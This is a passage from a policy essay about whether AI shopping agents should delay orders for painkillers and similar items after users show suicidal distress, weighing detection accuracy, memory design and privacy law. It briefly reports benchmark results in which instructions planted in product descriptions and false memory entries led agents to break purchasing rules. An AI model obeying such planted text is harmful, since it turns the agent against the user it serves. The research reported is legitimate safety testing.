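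The benefit of the locked container is much less certain to carry over to purchases through an AI agent, and a trial would have to test each part of the obstacle separately. Whenever users ordered a listed item, a provider could randomly assign them to one of four groups, regardless of what they had said beforehand. The first group would order as usual. The second would get the item only if they asked for it by name, with no suggestions from the agent. The third would have to confirm the order again after ten minutes, and the fourth would talk briefly with a pharmacist before the sale.

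The offer of help, the follow-up questions and the independent oversight could be the same as in the trial of shorter and longer holds suggested earlier. The provider would also need to ask about untreated pain and annoyance, because if it counted only abandoned orders, a chat that drove away people with headaches would look like a success.

A trial of purchasing agents would include far too few deaths to show an effect on them, but a trial in shops could be large enough. Yip and colleagues called for a trial that randomised many areas, and a government could run one by introducing locked storage district by district in random order. If locked storage reduced deaths, and the agent trial showed that only the chat with a pharmacist changed what people did, a provider would have a good reason to pay for pharmacists. If a ten-minute wait worked as well as the chat, the provider could use that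 instead and spare Ruth the conversation.

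## Can an agent tell who is in danger?

The locked containers in Hong Kong slowed down every customer, so nobody in the shop had to know who was in danger. An agent that holds back orders only after signs of distress has to know, or at least make a good guess, from what Ruth says and what she orders. Her words alone don't show whether she means to buy anything, and her order alone looks like many other people's orders for a painkiller that day. An agent that waits for both will interfere with far fewer people, but it must recognise the words and still have them available when the order arrives.

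### What people in a crisis say

Some people state their intention outright. *Medication-related suicide plans in children and adolescents* (Tripodi, Buda and colleagues, 2026) used software to search seven years of conversations with Crisis Text Line, an American text-message support service, and found 35,971 about an intentional overdose. In 5,691 of these (15.8%), the person named a specific medicine. Under-18s did so slightly less often than adults (14.0% compared with 17.4%), and they were particularly likely to plan to use over-the-counter medicines.

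An agent that only matched product names in a conversation against the basket would miss most of these people. The other 84% spoke of an overdose in general terms or mentioned only a type of medicine. To connect their words with an order, the agent would have to infer what they meant.

People who text a crisis line are looking for help, and its volunteers often ask them directly whether they have a plan. Someone chatting to a shopping assistant usually isn't seeking help or being asked about a plan, and may say much less. The comparison by age is also a little uncertain, because Tripodi and colleagues had to infer the age of 81% of the under-18s who named a medicine.

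AI companies see such statements in a small share of a very large number of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that share still holds among 1.2 billion weekly users, it comes to 1.8 million people a week. OpenAI warned that the estimate could change materially because, with such rare conversations, small differences in measurement have a large effect. The estimate also leaves out people in danger who have said nothing explicit.

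### How well models recognise distress

Current models usually respond well to a plain statement about suicide. In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to OpenAI's automated graders, 91% of the responses met its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in everyday use should be lower than 9%. But OpenAI set the standards itself, and the clinicians it asked to judge responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

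Outside testers have reported a similar strength, but also gaps. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that rates technology for families, found that four leading chatbots had improved at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but still failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people. Common Sense Media (2026) later reported that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis, and kept doing so when they pushed back or changed the subject.

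The results were more mixed for the teen version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 test messages called for a referral to a crisis line, a professional or some other medical help. ChatGPT gave one in 74% of those cases, and in 88% of the cases about suicide and self-harm. It also offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed them. A detector that made both kinds of mistake at a checkout would let some dangerous orders through and hold up some harmless ones.

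Replying kindly is also easier than acting on what a user has said. OpenAI offers alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's. Like a purchase hold, these alerts require the system to act outside the conversation. Common Sense Media's testers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, though some of these had been linked for longer. On accounts with weeks of such conversations, the testers received four alerts in total, including one three days after the first crisis-level message.

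The testers concluded that alerts depend more on a build-up of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is. If they are right, the design probably reduces false alarms, but a purchase hold that worked the same way would be too slow for Ruth, who places her order the next day.

### When the distress is veiled

In her original message, Ruth said she could not see things getting better but did not mention suicide. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models handle such indirect language, using a sample of 2,001 messages from a set of 10,003, mostly adapted from public posts in Singapore. The messages ranged from harmless figures of speech, such as complaining that work is killing you, to slang and hints about suicide that an outsider might not understand.

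Three clinicians and three peer-support workers had each labelled 30 messages and chosen suitable kinds of reply. The researchers then built software that imitated each person's judgement and applied it to the remaining messages. When a message called for emotional support, the models provided it between 90.5% and 99.9% of the time. When it called for a question, they asked one only 60.0% to 82.5% of the time. That gap matters for purchases because asking a question is the best way to find out whether someone who sends a message as ambiguous as Ruth's is in danger. Common Sense Media found an even larger gap after the launch of the teenage version of ChatGPT, with only 13% of replies to serious messages containing a question.

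*VEILED-SH* scores models' replies, so it shows only indirectly whether a model understood the message. A model can sound sympathetic to everyone without noticing which users are in danger.

The human experts also disagreed with one another. On average, two clinicians' labels for the same message overlapped by 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical, and two peer-support workers' labels by 0.51. A model's score therefore depends on whose judgement counts as correct. GPT 5.6 Terra's replies fully satisfied the software version of one clinician 78% of the time and that of another 37% of the time, partly because some clinicians wanted more from each reply.

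Tan and colleagues would probably class Ruth's original message as distress, a category that covers hopelessness and burnout without any wish to die. The plainer message imagined earlier would count as suicidal. A provider has to decide which of these categories can trigger a hold. If hopelessness is enough, the rule will cover Ruth's original message, but also messages from many people who have only had a bad week.

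### Why predicting suicide is harder than recognising distress

Doctors have tried for decades to predict which patients will die by suicide, with poor results. In 1983, the American psychiatrist Alex Pokorny reported on 4,800 veterans whom he had followed for about five years after they entered a psychiatric unit. He had identified 803 of them as at higher risk, and 30 of those died by suicide, as did 37 of the patients he had not identified. In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that predictions were only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time.

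Computer models that use health records have since done better. In 2018, Gregory Simon and colleagues analysed about 20 million visits by nearly three million American patients. The 5% of mental health visits that their model scored as riskiest accounted for 48% of the suicides that followed within 90 days. Even so, nearly all the patients seen at those visits survived. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a similar model to find the patients at highest risk, so clinicians can contact them and review their care. An evaluation linked the programme to fewer recorded suicide attempts but found no clear effect on deaths. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence still tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment.

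An agent has an easier job than Pokorny in one respect, because it only has to notice what someone has just said, not forecast several years ahead from a patient's history. But most people who talk about suicide do not go on to attempt it, so even an agent that understood every message perfectly would hold back many orders that would not have led to harm. The veterans' programme can tolerate these mistakes because a wrongly identified patient only receives extra attention, whereas a wrongly held order can leave someone in pain.

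### How many people a good detector gets wrong

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it leaves alone. A provider also needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are at risk, which depends heavily on how rare the risk is. Published tests seldom include the figures needed to calculate it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes strong results in detecting suicidal thoughts, but adds that few evaluations report sensitivity and specificity at thresholds that would matter to a clinician.

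The following example shows why rarity matters so much. All its inputs are assumptions, although the first borrows OpenAI's estimate.

- Of a million users, 0.15% are at risk, which is 1,500 people.
- The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.
- During the period that the agent considers, 5% of those at risk order a listed item, and so do 0.5% of everyone else.

The detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk. It also flags 9,985 (1%) of the 998,500 who are not. Only 12% of the people it flags are at risk, even though it classifies 99% of users correctly.

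If the agent acts only when a flagged user also orders a listed item, it will act on about 68 of the 1,350 people and about 50 of the 9,985.

| What triggers a hold | People at risk | Other people | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of distress alone | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| An order for a listed item alone | 75 | about 4,990 | 1.5% |
| Both | about 68 | about 50 | 57% |

Odds make it easier to see how the two signals combine. Before the agent knows anything about a user, the odds that she is at risk are 1,500 to 998,500, or about 1 to 666. A flag is 90 times as common among people at risk (90% compared with 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90. An order is ten times as common (5% compared with 0.5%), so it multiplies them by ten:

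(1 / 666) × 90 × 10 ≈ 1.35

Odds of 1.35 to 1 are a probability of 57%. Together, the two signals make it more likely than not that the person is at risk, though neither is strong enough to do so alone.

The assumed specificity may be too low for explicit statements. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of users would flag more than 1.1% in total, over seven times OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. OpenAI must therefore either make far fewer false alarms when it measures such conversations or correct for them. With a specificity of 99.9%, the positive predictive value of the words alone would rise to 57%, matching the combined rule in the example. That level would be hard to reach for veiled messages like Ruth's.

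The number of false alarms also determines whether people could check the agent's decisions. In the example, signs of distress alone produce 11,335 flags per million users, or 13.6 million a week across 1.2 billion users. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that already could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. The combined rule produces about 118 flags per million users, which trained staff might be able to handle, especially while so few people shop through agents.

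### When the two signals are not independent

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that a flag doesn't help predict whether someone will order a listed item once we know whether they are at risk. Statisticians call this conditional independence. In the example, it means that people the detector wrongly flags order listed items no more often than others who are not at risk.

That is doubtful for painkillers. People with long-term pain may tell an assistant on a bad day that they can't go on, and they also have more reason than most to order painkillers. If they make up many of the people wrongly flagged, the combined rule becomes much less accurate.

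| Share of wrongly flagged people who order a listed item | Correct holds | Wrong holds | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 68 | about 50 | 57% |
| 2% | about 68 | about 200 | 25% |
| 5% | about 68 | about 499 | 12% |

In the last row, wrongly flagged people order listed items as often as people at risk do, so an order adds no information and the result is no better than for words alone. An order also adds little information if the list includes products that many households buy. The 57% is therefore more realistic for an item like the one in *Scott* than for Ruth's painkiller.

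The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. People who state a plan outright may be more likely than other people at risk to order something for it. If 10% of correctly flagged people and 0.5% of wrongly flagged people ordered a listed item, the positive predictive value would be 73%.

### What the narrower rule misses

The combined rule acts on only 68 of the 1,500 people at risk. Most of the others place no order that an agent could hold. They may still be in danger from what they already have at home, so the assistant should respond to what they say whether or not they buy anything. Asking a question or giving a crisis number unnecessarily does little harm, so it makes sense to do either on much weaker evidence than the agent would need to hold an order.

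The detector also misses seven or eight of the 75 people at risk who do order a listed item. The rule will overlook others whom the example doesn't count, because its figure of 1,500 comes from an estimate of people who have said something explicit. Someone who confides in nobody, or only in a friend, looks like any other customer. So does someone who orders first and talks about suicide afterwards, when the parcel may already be on its way. In that case, an agent could still help by offering to cancel the order or arrange a return.

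### What the existing tests of shopping agents measure

Researchers have begun to test whether shopping agents behave safely, but their tests mostly cover other dangers. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 750 simulated tasks involving food delivery, local services and travel bookings. In each task, the researchers tried to make the agent break one of 15 rules, for example by putting misleading instructions in a product description. The rules forbid agents to buy unlawful items, pay without the user's final confirmation or share private information in an order. Across all the tasks, each agent broke the rule between 25% and 60% of the time.

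None of the 15 rules concerns a purchase after signs of distress. The closest one forbids an agent from ordering food or medicine that contains something the user is known to be allergic to. In both cases, the agent has to remember a fact about the user and apply it to a product that is harmless to most people. An allergy is much simpler, though. It rarely changes from one day to the next, and nobody disputes that the agent should avoid the product.

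Zheng and colleagues also found that adding the relevant written rules to agents' instructions for delivery tasks cut the success rate of harmful user requests from 20.3% to 4.6%. This suggests that a provider could improve its agent's behaviour considerably by telling it what to do after signs of distress, although such a rule would require more judgement than most of those tested.

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether shopping assistants notice hazards in how people plan to use a product. Experts wrote 48 questions with a hidden danger, such as an unsafe installation or a skincare product that could cause irritation if used wrongly. The best system gave a safe answer to 37.86% of them, compared with 77.08% for human experts. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both tests, so today's agents may well score higher.

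The hazards in *ShoppingComp* come from the product and how the buyer plans to use it, so an assistant can find them by reading about the product. Ruth's painkiller is safe when people follow the label, and the possible danger comes from her state of mind. Even if an assistant got a perfect score on *ShoppingComp*, we would know little about how it would handle her order. Neither test is designed to show what an agent does when someone in despair asks it to buy an ordinary product.

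### How to test a purchase after distress

A suitable test would build on the invented customers suggested earlier for comparing agents with pharmacists. Each customer would appear in several versions that differed in one respect at a time. She might say nothing unusual before ordering, use a harmless figure of speech, hint at hopelessness as Ruth did, or say plainly that she is thinking of suicide. Her basket might contain groceries alone, groceries with a painkiller, or a product with no household use. She might speak in the same chat as the order, in a chat the day before, or in another of the company's products.

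That makes 36 combinations for each customer, or 3,600 runs for 100 customers. Comparing the versions would show why an agent behaves as it does. An agent that holds the painkiller order as often after a figure of speech as after a plain statement is probably reacting to particular words. If it holds the order in the same chat but not the next day, it understood the message but did not retain it.

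Testers would record whether the agent asked how the customer was, offered help, placed the order and gave an honest explanation. They would not have to decide whether holding the order was right, which people dispute. Once the provider had published a rule, they could check whether the agent followed it. Where clinicians had to judge the quality of a reply, testers could report each clinician's score separately, as *VEILED-SH* does.

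VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, already provides part of the method. It uses simulated multi-turn conversations and criteria written by clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checks its automated scores against clinicians' judgements. A version for purchasing agents would add a simulated shop, a basket and a second day.

The test would need far more harmless orders than dangerous ones, because false alarms make a rare risk hard to detect. If an agent made no mistakes on 48 harmless orders, its true rate of wrongful holds could still be as high as about 6%. This limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of orders. To show that an agent wrongly held fewer than one harmless order in a thousand, testers would need to run about 3,000 of them with no mistakes.

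### When the conversation and the order are in different places

If Ruth had confided in the assistant and placed her order in the same chat, her words would have been part of the model's input when it filled the basket. A new chat starts without them unless another part of the system has stored them and supplies them to the model.

OpenAI has built such a system for conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A specialised model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests where the danger became clear only across several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the number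 of remaining failures is unknown. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats.

This shows that a provider can carry a warning from one day to the next. But OpenAI describes the summaries as a way to give safer answers and does not mention purchases. They are also meant for rare, high-risk situations, so Ruth's original message might not trigger one, though the plainer message probably would.

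A note can leave out what mattered in the conversation. "User is tired" would fairly summarize part of what Ruth said but omit her hopelessness. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI's summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual error may do little harm if it makes a reply slightly too cautious, but it matters more if it stops someone from getting medicine.

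The warning may also not pass from one product to another. A company may run its chatbot, shopping agent and payment service as separate systems, each with its own records. Even within one assistant, the part that talks to Ruth may send another program only a list of bread, coffee and painkillers to buy. Engineers could attach a caution mark to that list, with an expiry time. The shopping program could then take more care, but it would have to refer back to the first program to find out why or to ask Ruth a sensible question. If she talks to one company's assistant and shops with another's, the warning won't reach the second assistant unless the companies share data about her.

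A stored warning can also be wrong by the time the agent uses it. Ruth may have spoken to her sister on Wednesday morning and felt much better. Someone else in her household may be using the same account. The memory may also be unreliable. When Zheng and colleagues planted false entries in the stored histories of seven agents, six of the agents broke the rules in more than half of the tasks. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT agreed to remove a young user's description of serious symptoms from its memory on request.

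Before an agent acts on an earlier note of distress, it should check that the note is recent and is about the person placing the order, and then ask her how she is now. This requires the provider to have kept a record of her distress, and whether it should keep one depends on privacy as much as engineering.

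## What does acting on distress cost in privacy?

To hold back Ruth's painkiller on Wednesday, the provider needs a record from Tuesday that amounts to "this user may be suicidal". Ruth never said so in her original message, so the provider's software would have inferred it, perhaps wrongly. Other people could then use that inference for purposes unrelated to painkillers.

### Where the inference can go

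The inference that a user is in distress starts with one company but could spread well beyond it. A relative or the police would learn of it only if the provider decided to tell them.

| Who could learn it | What reaches them | How long they might keep it | What else they could use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's provider, including staff who review chats | Ruth's words and the inference | Until she deletes the chat, or longer in logs and backups | Advertising, training models, evidence in a lawsuit |
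| The provider's shopping program | A caution mark, if the provider passes one on | Hours or days, if the mark expires | Deciding what to recommend to her |
| The merchant | Nothing, if the agent leaves the painkiller out of the basket, but a hint if it orders and then cancels | Often years, with her order history | Marketing, or a risk score of its own |
| The payment firm | The merchant and the amount, and perhaps a refund | Often years, with its financial records | Fraud checks, but it could hardly guess the reason |
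| A relative or friend | That self-harm came up | For as long as they remember | Support, but also gossip or control |
| The police | Her name, her address and the supposed danger | Often years | Background checks and later police visits |

The last row has a precedent. American border officers refused entry to some Canadians because of past mental health crises. Ontario's privacy commissioner reported in 2014 that Toronto police had been adding every suicide attempt or threat they dealt with to a national database that the American officers could search.

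Within the provider, a user's privacy depends largely on what the assistant remembers. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to avoid saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless a user asks. ChatGPT still saves some of this information. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined roughly 12,000 saved memories and found 84 highly sensitive ones, belonging to 46 users. Some concerned an active mental health crisis, though a few of these users may have asked ChatGPT to remember it.

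OpenAI's safety summaries carry warnings from one chat to another. They would work for a purchase hold if they lasted for days, but if they lasted for months, Ruth would still have a record long after her bad week. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) covers only a feature that connects users' health accounts to ChatGPT. Whatever Ruth types in an ordinary chat falls under the company's general privacy policy, even if it reveals far more than her medical file.

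### What the law says about health data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process data about a person's health unless an exception applies. For a shop, the usual exception is the customer's explicit consent. In a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, the EU's highest court ruled that a customer's name, address and order details are health data when the order is for a medicine that only pharmacies may sell (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23*, 2024). This holds even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer is only probably the person who will take it.

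The judges refused to distinguish between types of medicine, so their reasoning may well extend to a painkiller from a supermarket. It applies more strongly to an inference that Ruth is suicidal, and a provider could not avoid the rule by arguing that the inference might be wrong. The court also allowed EU countries to let competitors sue over such breaches, so a rival shop could bring a case that Ruth would never bring herself.

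The GDPR's exception for protecting someone's life covers health data only when the person is unable to consent, and Ruth is able to. A European provider would therefore probably have to ask users beforehand whether it may use what they say to delay purchases. That would turn a hold based on distress into something close to precommitment, and people who declined would get no protection from it. The precommitment would also be weak, because the GDPR requires companies to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Ruth could withdraw hers on Wednesday, when she wanted the painkiller.

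In 2025, the European Commission considered changing how the law treats sensitive data, but Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the Commission had left the change out of its final proposal.

HIPAA, the main federal law on medical confidentiality in the United States, usually doesn't cover a company that runs a shopping assistant, however intimate the conversation. It binds health care providers, insurers and the firms that handle records for them, so a doctor who heard what Ruth said would have to keep it confidential. People often assume that the same protection covers anything they say about their health.

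Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) was meant to close that gap. It covers mental health information, including what a company infers from other data with an algorithm, and it counts inferring health data as collecting it. A company needs consent for a specified purpose unless the data is necessary for a service the person has requested. Ruth requested a painkiller, and delivering it doesn't require knowing about Tuesday. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and sharing the data requires separate consent. Ruth can also ask for a list of every third party that received her data, and have the data deleted.

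The act has exceptions for fraud, security and illegal activity, but no express exception for danger to the user's life. It also exempts data governed by federal financial privacy law, which probably includes much of what a payment firm holds. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, explains that both the state's attorney general and private individuals can enforce the act.

A provider in Washington could therefore be sued for either filling an order or holding it back. After *Scott*, a family might sue because the provider knew of the danger and sent the product anyway, and a user might sue under the privacy act because the provider inferred a danger and held back an order without consent. Asking every new user for consent would reduce the risk of a privacy suit, but the provider still wouldn't know what to do if someone refused and later said something alarming. Legislators could solve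 this with a narrow exception for safety records that a company keeps briefly and uses for nothing else.

### Samaritans Radar

On October 29, 2014, the British helpline charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free add-on for Twitter. It emailed users when someone they followed posted a phrase that suggested distress. The people who wrote the posts had never agreed to these alerts. Samaritans says it wanted to give friends a second chance to see a post they might have missed.

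The software scanned the posts of people who had not signed up for it, and nobody told them. Many Twitter users with mental health problems objected that bullies could subscribe as easily as friends, and that people would start to censor themselves in a place where they had found support. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently the following March, deleting all the data.

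Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces in full a letter in which Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, rejected Samaritans' argument that, because the posts were public, privacy was not an issue. The charity had stored account numbers, flagged posts and a count of flags for each person, and an email from Samaritans suggesting that someone was struggling carried more weight than the original post. The regulator also mentioned press figures suggesting that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law, although it knew of no complaint showing that anyone had been harmed. Radar ran for only nine days, which was too short to show whether the alerts helped anybody.

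Holding Ruth's order would be less intrusive, because the provider would be acting on something she had told it directly and wouldn't have to tell anyone else. But the regulator also asked whether people would reasonably expect their words to set off an alert, and that question applies to Ruth too. Few people would expect a remark about being worn out to affect the next day's grocery order.

### Facebook's suicide-detection programme

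Facebook has run its programme for much longer. In 2017 it began using software to look for posts and live videos by people who might be suicidal. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes how the software weighs the words of a post, the time and day, and the comments underneath, because worried friends often ask where the person is. Early versions mistakenly flagged too many jokes about homework. The software became more accurate after engineers trained it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless.

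Trained staff review what Facebook's software flags. They can show the person sources of help or, if the danger seems imminent, contact emergency services. The software gave nearly every post a score between zero and one, according to Business Insider's *Inside Facebook's suicide algorithm* (2019). Facebook kept low scores for 30 days and did not answer when asked how long it kept high ones.

Privacy experts wanted Facebook to ask for consent, or at least to let people opt out. A spokesperson told Business Insider that people opted in by using Facebook. Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, complained that the company would not publish the accuracy of its system for predicting suicide risk. Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, replied that too much detail could let people "play games with the system", as MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018)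 reported. That concern may justify keeping the phrases the software looks for secret, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of false alarms.

Others worried that such monitoring would spread. The law professor Ryan Calo told MPR News that companies might start with something everybody agrees is terrible and then extend the method to more and more things. In a passage quoted by New Atlas, the researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous asked what would happen when Amazon offered such a service based on purchase history. A purchasing agent's provider could now combine purchase history with what people say in private, which Facebook mostly did not have.

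Facebook has reported how often it alerted emergency responders, which Davis counted as 3,500 times in a year, or about ten a day, but not how many of the people it flagged were in danger. In one case from police files, the person denied being suicidal and officers took them to hospital for an assessment anyway. In another, the police gave the *New York Times* personal details of someone Facebook had flagged. A later review, *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, concluded that large, well-designed studies were still needed to establish whether the algorithm reduces suicides.

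European privacy law kept the full programme out of the EU. When Facebook proposed to introduce it there, Ireland's data regulator raised concerns about its legal basis and its safeguards for sensitive data, TheJournal.ie reported. In *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, Mosseri (2020) announced a limited version that could hide or remove posts but could not send them to a human reviewer. In an April 2022 update, he wrote that reviewers could now see flagged posts in the United Kingdom, after talks with its regulator. A flagged post there could then lead to a call to the emergency services, while in the EU it could still only be hidden or removed.

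### Telling a parent or a friend

OpenAI has taken a more cautious approach with adults. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) listed human review for cases of possible harm to others, and helpline referrals for people at risk of suicide. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In September, it announced a different plan for teenagers. It would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and the danger was imminent. OpenAI's alerts to parents were unreliable in Common Sense Media's tests.

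In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults name someone it could alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the chosen person must accept within a week. If ChatGPT later detects a serious concern, it first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they also find the concern serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. Users can remove their contact at any time.

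This avoids the main fault of Samaritans Radar, because Ruth would choose who hears about her and would know when it might happen. She would still lose some privacy, since strangers at OpenAI would read what she wrote. If a provider extended such alerts to held orders, the message should leave out the product, because her sister only needs to know that it would be a good time to ring.

Letting users choose the contact also guards against a problem Fortune (2017) raised about Facebook, that involving relatives can backfire when they are the cause of the distress. This helps less if a controlling partner insists on being the contact. The people who would benefit most may also never name one. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. She had confided in the chatbot but not in her parents, her therapist or her best friend.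 An alert might have been the only way for any of them to find out, but someone hiding her thoughts from everyone close to her might not have named a contact. The setting may also be hard to set up during a crisis, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

Clinicians who respond quickly to an alert may still learn something very private about a person they never reach. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* followed 650 users of a mental health chatbot that alerted clinicians. Within 30 days, 172 users had triggered at least one alert, mostly through a questionnaire. Where the researchers could calculate the delay, clinicians typically first tried to make contact within seven minutes. They reached 73 of the 172, including 44 who were already receiving mental health support, but never reached the other 99. Unlike Ruth, who was ordering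 groceries, these users had at least chosen to use a mental health service.

### When the police come

Meta, which owns Facebook, still alerts the emergency services when it believes someone is at imminent risk, according to Meta's *Suicide prevention*. In the United States, this often means police visit the person's home. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* quotes the ethicists Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, who reported that American police killed 1,362 people with mental health issues between 2015 and August 2020, 23% of everyone they killed in that period.

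These deaths occurred in every kind of encounter, including crimes in progress, so the figure does not measure the risk of a welfare check. Researchers would need the number of checks and the number of deaths during them to calculate that risk. The figure does show that sending police to someone in distress can be dangerous, and the danger is greater for Black people because American police use force against them more often. Lesser harms, such as an unwanted night in hospital or a police car outside the house, are probably much more common.

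Some visits must also have saved lives, and Facebook has described several that it believes did. An emergency call makes sense when someone says they are in immediate danger, whether or not they have ordered anything. A held order adds too little evidence of danger to justify a call, since many held orders come from people who want the product for an ordinary reason.

In *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction*, Marks recommends linking predictions only to "soft touch" responses. He was not writing about purchases, but a one-day hold is much closer to a soft touch than to a police visit. But an exception in American federal law lets communications companies disclose messages to the authorities when they believe in good faith that someone's life is at risk. If it covers chatbots, a provider in Washington might find it legally safer to report Ruth to the police than to delay her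 painkiller purchase.

### Keeping less of what Ruth said

A provider can reduce these risks by storing less, but each way of doing so gives up some protection.

The simplest design responds to distress only within the same chat and remembers nothing afterward. If Ruth confides and orders in one conversation, the agent asks her a question and perhaps holds the order. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes temporary chats that already work without memory. But this design doesn't help if Ruth confides in one chat on Tuesday and orders in another on Wednesday, and anyone can get around it by opening a new chat.

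To cover Wednesday, the provider could store only a temporary instruction, such as "ask before buying listed items until Thursday evening", without the reason. But the agent then couldn't tell Ruth why it was asking, and she is owed an explanation. Deletion can also take longer than users expect. Washington's act allows up to six months to clear deleted data from backups, and in 2025 an American court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, for months, as possible evidence in a copyright case. If Ruth came to harm, her family and the provider might each want the record that the provider had promised to erase.

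Ruth's phone could store the flag and check her basket instead. The provider would then have no central file of suicidal users to lose or sell. But the most capable models run on company servers, so her words would usually go there anyway. A flag on her phone also wouldn't affect an order from her laptop, and a partner who knew her passcode might find it. The phone would also need a copy of the list of items, and the provider would have to keep people from reading it.

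The merchant is the easiest party to keep from learning about Ruth's distress. If the agent leaves the painkiller out of the basket, the shop sees only an order for bread and coffee. The agent should do this before checkout, because a cancelled medicine order might lead the shop to wonder why. But this also means that a pharmacist who could have talked to Ruth never learns that she might need help.

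Finally, Ruth could have the right to see the flag and clear it. That would correct many mistakes and fits the access and deletion rights in European and Washington law, but it would also let someone in danger remove the hold in seconds. A provider could ask how she is before clearing the flag, but if it then refused, its users would mostly be unable to exercise the right.

None of these designs removes the basic trade-off, because the provider can delay orders for days only if it remembers the message for days. If Tuesday's message affects orders for two days, the provider must remember it for two days. If every order placed in that time has to wait a full day, the provider must remember the message for three days, because Ruth might order on Thursday evening.

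Keeping flags for longer also means storing more of them. The detector in the earlier example flagged 13.6 million of 1.2 billion users each week. If the provider deleted each flag after two days, it would hold about 3.9 million at any time. Keeping them for 30 days would raise that to about 58 million, or somewhat fewer if the software flagged the same people repeatedly. Most of those flags would be wrong, but people could still lose jobs or relationships if a thief published them. Storing more flags would also make it harder for the company to deny knowing about a danger, as EPIC argued in Amazon's case.

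### Finding out how much memory a hold needs

The most useful missing fact is how long people wait between telling an assistant about their distress and ordering a listed item. A provider could measure this from its own records, with independent oversight, and publish only the totals. If most such orders came in the same chat, a design that stored nothing would miss few of them. If they typically came a day later, a two-day flag would be easier to justify. If they came weeks later, users would probably not accept a flag that lasted long enough to catch them.

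Outsiders could check who receives an assistant's inference that a user is in distress. Volunteers in Washington could talk to an assistant under realistic test conditions, place orders, and then use their legal right to request their data and a list of the companies that received it. If the list included a merchant or an advertising firm, there would be little reason to trust the provider's promises about privacy.

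Companies that call the police should publish how many people they reported, how many were in danger, and how many were hospitalised against their will or with injuries. Facebook could have produced such figures at any time since 2017. The British launch in 2022 was a good opportunity for it to compare people's experiences before and after reviewers could act.

Providers also need to know what users would agree to. They could describe what would be recorded, when the record would expire and who could see it, then ask people whether they would switch the hold on. The people asked should include some who have been through a suicidal crisis. Providers should then check whether those who switched it on became less willing to confide. If most people accepted a two-day flag that nobody else could see but refused a 30-day one, a provider would have a limit based on its users' wishes. If they refused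 both, a hold that carries over from one day to the next would intrude too much on privacy, and the agent should act only on what Ruth says in the chat where she places the order.
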